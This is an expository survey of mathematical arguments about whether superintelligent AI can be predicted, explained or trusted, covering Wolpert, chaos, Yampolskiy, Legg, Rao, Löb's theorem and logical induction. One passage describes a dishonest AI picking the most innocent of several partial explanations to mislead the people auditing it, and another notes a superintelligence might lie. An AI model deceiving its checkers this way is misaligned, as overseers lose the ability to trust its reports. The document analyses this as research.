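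The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut. Wolfram conjectures that such computations are common in nature, but irreducibility is hard to prove even for simple rules. In 2019 he offered a prize for determining whether there is a shortcut for computing the central column of Rule 30, whose cells look random. If he is right about nature, a superintelligence could work through these computations faster than humans but could not skip most of the steps.

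Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that an irreducible process can still have a predictable summary. They divided the row of cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that records one fact about it, and looked for a rule that predicts the new cells using only the new cells. Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if all three cells are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black. From a random start, the pattern looks disordered. But an observer can divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether each block is completely black. Three steps later, a block is completely black if and only if it and the blocks on either side were completely black at the start. Solid black patches therefore shrink from both ends and disappear, and the observer can calculate when a patch will vanish without following the individual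 cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110, but none for the other sixteen, including Rule 30. A summary may be predictable only because it leaves out nearly everything of interest, and no summary makes the undecidable questions about Rule 110 decidable. Still, physicists often rely on predictable summaries. For example, a simple law relates the pressure in a tyre to the temperature, although nobody can follow the individual molecules. People might likewise foresee some general features of a world after a singularity, even if each step were irreducible, provided those features follow laws of their own.

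### Predictors inside the universe they predict

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives a limit on prediction that depends only on the fact that anything that predicts the universe is part of it. The limit applies even to finite systems and arbitrarily fast computers.

For example, suppose Alice's machine has to answer the question "Will Bob's machine answer yes?" and Bob's machine has to answer "Will Alice's machine answer no?" Alice's machine is right only if the two answers match, and Bob's is right only if they differ, so at least one machine must be wrong, however much information they have and however fast they calculate.

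Wolpert's framework treats observing, predicting and remembering as ways of answering yes-or-no questions about the universe. Roughly, one device strongly infers another if it can be set up to correctly report the other's answer to any question the other might receive. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states the theorem that no two devices can strongly infer each other. Wolpert also defines a strong inference device, his framework's counterpart to a universal Turing machine, and shows that no universe can contain more than one.

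Under these theorems, a superintelligence might strongly infer every human forecaster, and then no human forecaster could strongly infer the superintelligence. But the theorems do not imply that greater intelligence confers this advantage. Like the halting proof, they rule out only a forecaster who is never wrong.

### Chaos and foresight

Chaos limits prediction for a more familiar reason. If a small error *δ* in the starting position grows at a steady exponential rate *λ*, it reaches a size Δ that ruins the forecast after a time

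*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the forecast.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses this to argue that a superintelligence could predict little further ahead than people can. In its example, an object starts at 0.5 metres, and every second its position is squared and then reduced by 1.9. An observer who measures the starting position to within an angstrom, about the width of an atom, can predict the object's position for 49 seconds. A superintelligence that measured a million times more precisely could predict it for 74 seconds. Even measuring down to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, would extend the forecast only about threefold. The paper also cites research suggesting that no amount of data will allow local weather forecasts more than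 about 15 or 16 days ahead.

The calculation is sound, but the paper goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people at planning. An agent that can keep correcting its course does not need long forecasts. Cyclists stay upright even though they cannot predict how the bicycle will wobble a minute from now. Chaos can even make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular motion.

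The paper's second argument comes from chess. In 100 middlegame positions, the program Stockfish chose the best move about as often after searching 8 million positions as after searching a billion. This shows that one program gains little from deeper search. But the paper also reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively. AlphaZero searched far fewer positions and evaluated them better, so better evaluation can improve play even when deeper search no longer does.

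Where chaos limits foresight, it limits both people and superintelligences, which narrows the difference between them. Some general features of a chaotic system also remain predictable. A rough measurement is enough to know that the object in the example always stays between −2 and 2 metres.

### A theory of everything

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that a complete theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. Some truths would then be unprovable in it, and they suggest that these include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They also cite undecidable problems like the spectral gap as evidence. They conclude that no algorithmic theory can describe all of reality, and that physics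 needs an additional layer of "non-algorithmic understanding". Since any simulation would be an algorithm, they also conclude that the universe "is definitely not a simulation".

They follow Lucas and Penrose in holding that humans have a non-algorithmic understanding that computers lack. If they were right, some of what humans understand would be beyond computers, which is the opposite of the event horizon thesis. However, they give no new defence against the standard objection to Lucas's argument.

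Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment on the paper, points out that a process can follow its rules without anyone being able to prove everything about it. His example is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton that can carry out any computation. No algorithm can always tell whether a pattern in it will eventually settle down, but an ordinary computer can run any finite pattern one step at a time. A simulation of the universe would likewise only have to compute what happens next. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature does something no algorithm can do. Redden goes too far when he says that the Church–Turing thesis excludes such processes, because the thesis is about what algorithms can do, and whether nature does more is a question for physics.

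The step from Gödel's theorems to black holes is also weak. Gödel's method constructs a sentence about whole numbers, and Faizal and colleagues do not show that the state of any black hole depends on a sentence like it. The spectral gap result does not show this either, because the undecidable question concerns an infinite system, and an algorithm can calculate the gap of every finite piece of it. *Undecidability in Spacetime Geometry via the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) tries to connect the two subjects more directly. It uses a conjectured equivalence between theories of gravity and quantum theories without gravity to extend the spectral gap result to the shape of spacetime, so it also requires an infinite limit.

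The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, objects that Faizal and colleagues assume what they set out to prove, since nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity. Measurements alone could never show that a quantity is uncomputable, because a program can output any finite list of results by storing the list and printing it.

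## Attempts to prove that advanced AI must be unexplainable

The theorems about proofs, computers and physical systems are not about explanation, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to connect them to it. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a superintelligence could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people could not understand some of the explanations it did give. If he is right, a superintelligence would be incomprehensible as well as unpredictable, which he treats as separate claims.

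### Complete accuracy and complete understanding

Yampolskiy defines unexplainability to mean that some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation. The two definitions are equivalent if "comprehensible" means that some human could completely understand the explanation.

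His example is a bank's neural network that rejects a mortgage application based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight in the network is accurate but useless. People can follow an explanation that gives only the two most important facts, but it is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

A short explanation of an AI's decision can be accurate even if it leaves out most of the facts the AI considered. Suppose a bank's neural network scores loan applicants on 100 facts by adding up points, and approves anyone who scores zero or more. One applicant's income and debts subtract 60 points, and the other 98 facts can never add more than 50. The bank can then accurately say that income and debts were enough for a refusal, whatever the other facts were. For an applicant with a borderline score,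 an accurate explanation may have to be much longer. To prove that advanced AI must be unexplainable, Yampolskiy therefore needs to show that some decisions have no accurate explanation that people could understand.

### Explanations as proofs

Yampolskiy starts from the idea that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. For example, a chess program can explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. He then matches AI decisions with conjectures about whole numbers, and explanations with proofs of those conjectures. Gödel's first theorem implies that some true conjectures are unprovable, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

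Such conjectures are unprovable only relative to a particular formal system, but matching them with decisions is a bigger problem. Yampolskiy admits that the matching need not preserve a decision's meaning, but he still considers it a useful way to show impossibility. It could show that explaining a decision is impossible only if an explanation would prove the matching conjecture. If someone numbered the recipes in a cookbook and matched recipe 12 with an unprovable conjecture, a cook could still explain recipe 12.

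Whether Gödel's theorem limits an explanation also depends on what is being explained. The theorem is no obstacle to explaining how a program reached its decision. The program took finitely many steps, and a record of them proves that it gives this output for this input. Even very weak systems of arithmetic can check such a record. If people instead want to know whether the decision was correct, there may be no proof in a given system. For example, a program might bet that Goldbach's conjecture is true. If no proof exists, the program did not have one either, so an accurate explanation would describe what led it to make the bet, such as a long search that found no counterexample.

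Most explanations are not proofs. A doctor can explain that she prescribed an antibiotic because the infection was probably bacterial, even though she cannot prove that it was bacterial.

Yampolskiy makes a stronger argument when he says that some explanations would be too long for anyone to read. He points out that people could in principle convert any AI into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which would be readable but not understandable. This is a real obstacle, but it comes from the length of the explanation and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

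### The ladder of automata

Yampolskiy's second argument uses a ranking of simple machines that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can check whether a row of brackets has an even length, but not whether every bracket has a partner, because there may be more open brackets than it has states. A pushdown automaton also has a stack, which is a pile of notes, and it can read only the top one. It can match brackets, but it cannot check whether a row of letters consists of some number of *a*s, then equally many *b*s, then equally many *c*s. A machine with a tape as long as its input can do that, and a Turing machine, whose tape is unlimited, can do still more. Yampolskiy suggests that people will fail to comprehend a superintelligence, just as simpler machines fail at these tasks.

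A person's place on this ladder depends on whether she has paper. She can hold about seven items in her head, and Yampolskiy cites a model of human computation that is much weaker than a Turing machine. But Turing designed his machine as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. With unlimited paper and time, she is on the top rung, and no computer program is above her. If her paper is limited, she is strictly a finite automaton, but so is every real computer, because its memory is also limited.

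Yampolskiy largely concedes this. He does not assume that a superintelligence will compute anything a Turing machine cannot, and he says that people and superintelligences belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time". They still differ in speed and memory, which makes some tasks infeasible for people. But people may still understand those tasks, just as anyone can understand the rule about *a*s, *b*s and *c*s without being able to check a row of a trillion letters.

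### Counting mental states

The third argument comes from Yampolskiy's earlier work on possible minds. Every mind has a finite number of states, but there are infinitely many possible minds, so some have far more states than any human mind. By the pigeonhole principle, a human mind cannot have a separate state for each state of one of these larger minds. Yampolskiy concludes that a human could never fully understand one.

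This follows only if fully understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states. Each switch added to a row of light switches doubles the number of possible settings, so a long enough row has more states than a human mind. The row is still easy to understand, because each switch is either on or off regardless of the others. The same requirement would also prevent a superintelligence from understanding itself, since a full copy of its own states would leave no room for any other thought.

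Engineers have a more realistic standard for models. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved the good regulator theorem, which says that the simplest device that controls a system as well as possible must behave like a model of that system. The model can merge many of the system's states into one. A heating controller, for example, needs to represent the temperature of a house but not the position of every air molecule. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who include the theorem in their survey of impossibility results, add that control can be good enough without being optimal. Controlling a system is different from understanding it, but both depend less on how many states the system has than on whether a simpler description captures what is important.

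Yampolskiy also argues that no one has ever scored as high as 250 on an IQ test, so a concept that required an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone. But modern IQ scores compare people with one another, so they cannot measure how much intelligence a concept requires. The scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a bell curve, a score of 250 would belong to about one person in 10^23, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

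### How the survey grades these claims

In a later survey with Mario Brcic, Yampolskiy listed impossibility results in a table and marked his own claims of unexplainability and incomprehensibility as unproven. The only version of incomprehensibility that the table lists as proven is a theorem that the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth published in 2006. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains the theorem for a wider audience.

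| Claim | Proven? | Assumptions listed in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplainability | No | An explanation is a proof; unprovability or undefinability applies; the system is honest or its full model is available |
| Incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy's version | No | An explanation is a proof; unverifiability, unsurveyability or undefinability applies; the system is honest or its full model is available |
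| Incomprehensibility, Charlesworth's version | Yes | To comprehend software is to produce proofs about it, in a game about halting |

Undefinability is Tarski's theorem that a formal system cannot define truth for its own language. Unsurveyability is the claim that some proofs are too long for people to take in. The survey also marks this claim as unproven.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also criticise the definitions in Yampolskiy's paper, which vaguely equates understanding with checking a proof and does not specify how to measure accuracy. They add that researchers do not seem to have studied or measured human limits very well, and that impossibility results become much less strict once people accept probable conclusions instead of certain ones.

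### Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem

Charlesworth's theorem is about a game with two players, who may be people, computers or teams of both. Each player receives the text of a program that needs no input and tries to decide whether it will ever stop. There is no time limit, and a player may decline to answer. A player wins by being right when the other is wrong, or by proving both the right answer and that the other player will not give it.

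Let *A* be any agent, and let *S* be a program that plays this game. Suppose *A* can do four things:

- prove, for every program, whether *S* gives a wrong answer about it
- prove what *S* answers, whenever *S* gives an answer and such a proof exists
- prove that whenever *S* produces an output, it is an answer to the question it received
- combine these facts with some true axioms that Charlesworth supplies, in up to three simple logical steps

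The theorem is that *A* can then prove that *S* is not as good as *A* at the game, because there is a program that *A* gets right and *S* does not.

That program, *S*′, is built like the one in the halting proof, so it does the opposite of whatever *S* answers about it. If *S* never answers, *S*′ waits forever, so *S* cannot be right about *S*′. If *S* gives a wrong answer, *A* can prove which answer it gave, and the other answer is correct. If *A* can prove that *S* does not give a wrong answer, then *S* gives no answer, and *A* can conclude that *S*′ runs forever.

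So no agent can do all four things for software that is as good as the agent at this game. Unlike Lucas's argument about minds and machines, the theorem does not assume that anyone is infallible. *S* may be wrong nearly all the time, and *A* may make mistakes about everything except *S*. The theorem also applies to people working with computers, but the conclusion is then about the whole team.

But Charlesworth's four conditions are a strange test of understanding, because a person could fail them for a program that a child could understand. Suppose *S* is a one-line program that always answers "stops". It is wrong about exactly those programs that run forever, so to meet the first condition *A* would have to solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

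The proof uses only what *A* can show about *S*′, so the conditions could be much weaker. Charlesworth notes that the demand for correctness could be greatly reduced. The theorem would then rule out much less. An engineer might understand everything about how a program works, and the only thing they couldn't determine might be how it responds to another program designed to contradict it.

Charlesworth used the word "understand" in the 2006 statement of the theorem, then replaced it in 2014 with phrases about deduction for greater clarity. To extend the argument from software to understanding in general, he relies on a thesis, based on remarks by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding something in the physical world requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Even if that is true, making some deductions about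 a program requires much less than proving, for every input, whether the program makes a mistake.

Yampolskiy uses the theorem to argue that a system that cannot comprehend itself could not explain itself. That does not follow, because the system could provide its code and a record of its steps without being able to prove anything about them.

The theorem allows a difference between people and a superintelligence. People could not meet the four conditions for a program that solves every halting problem they can solve, but a superintelligence might meet them for a program as good as people at the game. The superintelligence still could not meet them for a program as good as itself, so the limit applies to every agent that examines its equals or superiors.

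### Powerful predictors that nobody can identify

A different theorem suggests that the most powerful learning programs must be complicated, and that beyond some point no proof can identify them. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that write endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

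Every predictor has a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each guess, so the program needs to be only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to *n* bits must therefore be at least about *n* bits long itself. If it were much shorter, the sequence it always gets wrong would be one of those it can learn, which is a contradiction.

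Such predictors exist. One of them contains a single number, *h*, which counts the programs of up to *n* bits that write digits forever. It runs all the programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have written one more digit than the predictor has received. It then finds the first program whose output matches the sequence so far and copies that program's next digit. After enough digits, only programs that generate the right sequence still match. The method can be described in a few sentences, but writing down *h* takes up to about *n* bits.

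Let *P*ₙ be the set of predictors that can learn every sequence generated by a program of at most *n* bits. Legg's theorem is:

For every consistent formal system *F* that can express statements of the form "*p* is in *P*ₙ", there is a number *m* such that *F* cannot prove any true statement of this form in which *n* is greater than *m*.

The proof resembles one that Gregory Chaitin gave for Gödel's theorem. Suppose *n* is a million and *F* proves that some predictor is in *P*ₙ. A program could search the proofs in *F* until it found such a proof, and then print the predictor. It would need to contain the axioms and rules of *F*, the search code, and the number one million, which takes only 20 binary digits. If all this came to a few thousand bits, the program would describe the predictor in a few thousand bits. But a predictor in *P*ₙ has no description much shorter than a million bits,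 so *F* cannot contain such a proof. This argument assumes that the relevant proofs in *F* have true conclusions, which is a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. Legg estimates that *m* would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and computer.

The theorem limits what people can prove about a predictor but doesn't stop them from understanding it. Anyone who has followed the description above knows how that predictor works. When *n* is large, *F* cannot prove that a predictor with a particular value of *h* can learn all those sequences. A superintelligence that relied on a fixed formal system would face the same limit when choosing its successor. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, which fairly describes how researchers now build AI.

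People are also unlikely to meet the sequences that require such complicated predictors, because those sequences are practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* digits some program can write in fewer than 2^*n* steps, once *n* is large enough. That predictor is far too slow to use, however, and the theorem doesn't show how complicated a fast predictor of ordinary sequences would have to be.

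### The price of a shorter explanation

In another mathematical argument, Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He concludes that some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the model and data behind them. The counting is correct, but it does not show that a real AI's decisions are ones that cannot be shortened in this way. Compression programs work well on most documents because documents contain patterns, and AI models also depend on patterns in their data.

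Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the comparison precise. Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that imitates it. The complexity *K* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that

if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*,

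where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is very short. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *f* would be no more complex than *g*.

The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for *f*, not with the size of the AI. A network with a million weights that tells odd numbers from even ones has a perfect one-line explanation. The theorem also guarantees only a single error. Suppose a bank's system follows a one-page rule for everyone except one customer, whose very long account code it treats differently. An explanation that leaves out this exception is wrong only for that customer. A short program can also be hard to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, who wrote that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information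 in something, not how hard it is to understand.

Rao also estimates how long an explanation must be to reach a given accuracy. Suppose the system takes *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and its output changes at most *L* times as fast as its input. One can divide the possible inputs into small cubes and give one output for each cube. To keep every error below *δ*, this takes on the order of

(*L*/*δ*)^*d* log(*L*/*δ*) bits.

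Halving the allowed error requires about four times as many cubes with two input numbers, and about 2^100 times as many with a hundred. But this is only an upper limit, and a particular system may have a far shorter explanation. Rao states a lower limit for every system of this kind. That cannot be right, because a system that always gives the same output fits the description, and a single number explains it perfectly.

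The trade-off is most severe for systems without any pattern. Suppose someone fills in a table of yes-or-no answers by tossing a coin for every possible input. If the table is large, Rao's counting argument shows that any explanation shorter than about 18 percent of the table will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. The argument does not support Rao's stronger claim that this holds for explanations nearly as long as the table. But nobody could train an AI to fill in the rest of such a table from examples, because those answers would give no clue to the others.

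Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error at once. The complexity gap theorem alone does not establish this, because one error in a billion inputs may well be negligible. Rao also finds that an explanation that only needs to be accurate for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers the whole system. This matters for Yampolskiy's claim because the claim is about particular decisions, and the bank can explain one refusal without explaining its whole network.

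These results therefore support the claim that explainability requires some loss of accuracy, but not that it is impossible in general. Karpowicz (2025) is similarly cautious in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, which proves a trade-off involving made-up answers only under stated conditions and offers a comparison with Gödel only as speculation.

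A shortened explanation may still be a serious problem, because the system that gives it can choose what to leave out. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is a record of the entire computation, or something equivalent. Several different shorter accounts may fit the same decision, and a dishonest system can pick the most innocent one. The better it understands the people checking it, the more it can deceive them. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but people already deceive each other this way in courtrooms and politics. An auditor who can rerun the system has a partial defence. If a bank's system claims that an applicant's address made no difference, the auditor can change the address and see whether the decision changes.

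## Whether a weaker reasoner can trust a stronger one

Anyone who builds a smarter mind has to judge it before it has made any decisions that an auditor could test. Deep Blue's builders could not predict the exact moves of a player better than themselves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, applies the same limit to whoever approves a smarter successor, who must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do.

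The approval has to rest on a general claim instead. Suppose an AI that controls a dam's gates is writing the program that will replace it. It can't list everything the new program will do, but it might prove that the water will stay below the top of the wall whatever the program does with the gates. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* turns this into a rule that a reasoner should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "every action" that cover many cases without naming any.

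In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares asked how a self-improving AI could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has produced much of the research on this problem. People who switch on a superintelligence would face a similar problem, and they might know less about its program than the dam's AI knows about its replacement.

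### Löb's theorem

A natural plan is to build a successor that acts only on proofs. Call the old agent *A* and the new one *B*. Both reason in the formal system *F*, and neither does anything until it has found a proof in *F* that the action is safe. *A* may therefore switch *B* on only if *F* proves that everything *B* does will be safe. The proof looks easy:

1. *B* takes an action only if *F* proves that the action is safe.
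2. If *F* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action that *B* takes is safe.

*A* can establish the first step by reading *B*'s program. Although *A* already acts on proofs in *F*, *F* cannot prove the second step unless it also proves that every action is safe.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any formal system *F* with enough arithmetic, and any sentence *S*,

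if *F* proves "if *F* proves *S*, then *S*", then *F* proves *S*.

*F* can prove the statement "if *F* proves *S*, then *S* is true" only if *F* also proves *S*. For example, nobody knows whether Peano arithmetic can prove Goldbach's conjecture. If it cannot, it also cannot prove the weaker claim that *if* it proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

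1. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* proves *S*, then *S*".
2. Add to *F* the axiom that *S* is false, and call the larger system *F*′.
3. *F*′ can now prove that *F* does not prove *S*, since otherwise *S* would be true.
4. If *F* does not prove *S*, then adding the axiom that *S* is false leads to no contradiction. *F*′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves that *F*′ is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, *F*′ is therefore inconsistent.
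6. So assuming in *F* that *S* is false leads to a contradiction, which means that *F* proves *S*.

Let *S* be "opening all the gates at once is safe". If *F* could prove the second step of *A*'s plan, it would also prove *S* and the corresponding sentence for every other action, so an agent that could approve its successor in this way would approve any action. *A* could still vouch for *B*'s proofs about actions that *A* had already proved safe, but Vinge's Principle implies that *A* does not know in advance which actions it would need to prove safe.

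### The Löbian obstacle and its price

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A "tiling" agent approves successors very similar to itself, so its design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

Giving *B* a stronger system does not help. A stronger system proves everything that *F* does, so if *F* proved that the stronger system's theorems are true, it would also prove that its own are. *B* can be given a weaker system instead. For instance, second-order arithmetic can prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so an agent using second-order arithmetic can approve one using Peano arithmetic. But then each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before.

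This obstacle depends on logical strength and has little to do with intelligence. *A* cannot approve a copy of itself, even a slower one. But it can approve a successor that thinks a million times faster and finds proofs *A* would never have found, provided that the successor reasons from weaker axioms. The theorem limits trust in systems that are logically at least as strong as *A*, and a superintelligence need not be that strong.

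The simplest of several partial remedies is to have each successor use a slightly weaker formal system than its predecessor. The systems are built by starting with Peano arithmetic, adding axioms stating that whatever it proves is true, then adding axioms stating the same about the enlarged system, and repeating this a million times. An agent that starts with the strongest system can approve a million generations of successors, and the last one can still use all of Peano arithmetic. However, someone has to choose the number of generations in advance, and a program that often makes small changes to itself might use them up quickly. Adding an axiom stating that whatever the system itself proves is true would not solve this, because by Löb's theorem that system would prove every sentence, including "0 = 1".

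Schemes that try to let trust continue forever can fail in another way, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but it does not matter when. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's to make sure the button gets pressed, so it does not press it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

Another remedy is to examine each action instead of approving the successor once. If *B* presents a proof in *F* that a particular action is safe, *A* can check the proof and accept the conclusion, because it reasons in *F* too. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, since *A* has an actual proof. Amin proposes something similar in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* for programs that can rewrite themselves, which would have to supply a proof with every change. The drawback is that someone has to keep checking, and a successor that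 acts quickly may have to wait.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

These remedies all still require proof. Mathematicians use ZFC even though they cannot prove its consistency from its own axioms. Most are confident that it is consistent, since about a century of heavy use has produced no known contradiction. To reason similarly, an agent needs a way to be reasonably confident in mathematical statements it has not proved.

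Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of what she knows, so it cannot represent her uncertainty about a calculation she hasn't done. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything it follows from. You would therefore have to be as sure about the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if you had never calculated it.

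*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this assumption with a rule about betting. In its setup, every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a price of 50 cents means 50 percent. A slow theorem prover keeps producing new results, and the reasoner revises its prices every day.

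Imaginary traders try to profit from bad prices. Each trader is a program that works out its trades in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This rule forces the prices to become sensible. If a sentence and its negation both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and one of them must be worth a dollar. Similarly, if the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for uncalculated digits, a trader who sells them will gain about 20 cents per share on average, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. To avoid losing money forever, the reasoner has to lower the price to about 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

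Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that satisfies the rule. Each day it calculates how a growing collection of traders would respond to different prices, then sets prices at which their combined trades would gain almost nothing, whatever the answers to the open questions turn out to be.

Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so bets on them can never be settled. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid only when someone found a proof, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable instead of whether it is true. Logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the results so far. Even a sentence known to be unprovable can therefore have a probability above zero. For example, a logical inductor that works from Peano arithmetic never becomes certain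 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it becomes increasingly confident that proofs below a certain length contain no contradiction, and that length can grow very fast.

### Trusting a later self

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later judgement more than its present one. Roughly, given that its probability for a sentence will be above 90 percent next year, it already assigns that sentence a probability of at least about 90 percent. If it didn't, a trader could buy at a low price now and sell at a higher price later. This trust doesn't require the inductor to predict which sentences it will believe next year, so it is compatible with Vinge's Principle.

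*A*'s plan failed at the step "if *F* proves that an action is safe, it is safe". The inductor has a weaker version of this step, in which its later self's confidence is good evidence but not a guarantee. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities.

The inductor can also handle sentences that refer to themselves. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If it is, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, the sentence is false and they should sell. Over time, the inductor's price for sentences like this gets so close to 50 cents that no fast trader can reliably tell whether it is below.

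So incompleteness limits what a reasoner can prove about its successor, but it does not rule out well-founded confidence. Garrabrant and colleagues still call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power, does not make decisions, and gives no useful limit on how long its beliefs, which can be almost anything early on, will take to become good.

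A logical inductor also only has to trust a later version of itself, which runs the same algorithm and is still designed to set accurate prices. People would know much less about a superintelligence. In Vingean uncertainty, an observer who knows an agent's goal can predict the outcome but not the moves. People's confidence in a superintelligence would likewise depend on what they knew about its goal, because it might be right about nearly everything and still lie about some of it.

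Demski and colleagues say that one decision-making agent trusts another if, given the chance to change the other, it would prefer not to. An agent can fail to trust itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It wins $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If each time it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand to always choose green.

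They prove that, if problems like this do not arise, a certain kind of agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. The proof needs other strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also correctly estimate, or overestimate, how good its future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admit that this last assumption nearly breaks the rule that an agent cannot foresee its successor's thinking, and say that such theorems "have a long way to go" before they can provide significant practical advice.

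### A blind spot that people can see

If people did trust a powerful AI completely, they would be able to see something that it could not. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove this using three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may reply "don't know" as often as it likes.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
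- A system is human-level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. Their main example is deciding whether a program is well-behaved, which here means that it stops on every input. The system, called *M*, may answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

The simplest version assumes that *M* always finishes and uses no randomness. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, *Q*, much like the one in the halting proof: it gives its own text to *M*, loops forever if *M* answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. The proof has two parts, or lemmas:

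1. If *M* is accurate, *Q* is well-behaved. If *M* called *Q* well-behaved, *Q* would loop forever and *M* would be wrong. An accurate *M* therefore gives another answer, and *Q* stops.
2. If *M* is accurate, it never calls *Q* well-behaved, for the same reason.

Anyone who trusts *M* can use the first lemma to conclude that *Q* is well-behaved. *M* can never produce this conclusion, so it is not human-level. In this version, people hardly need to trust *M*, because they can run *Q* and see that it stops.

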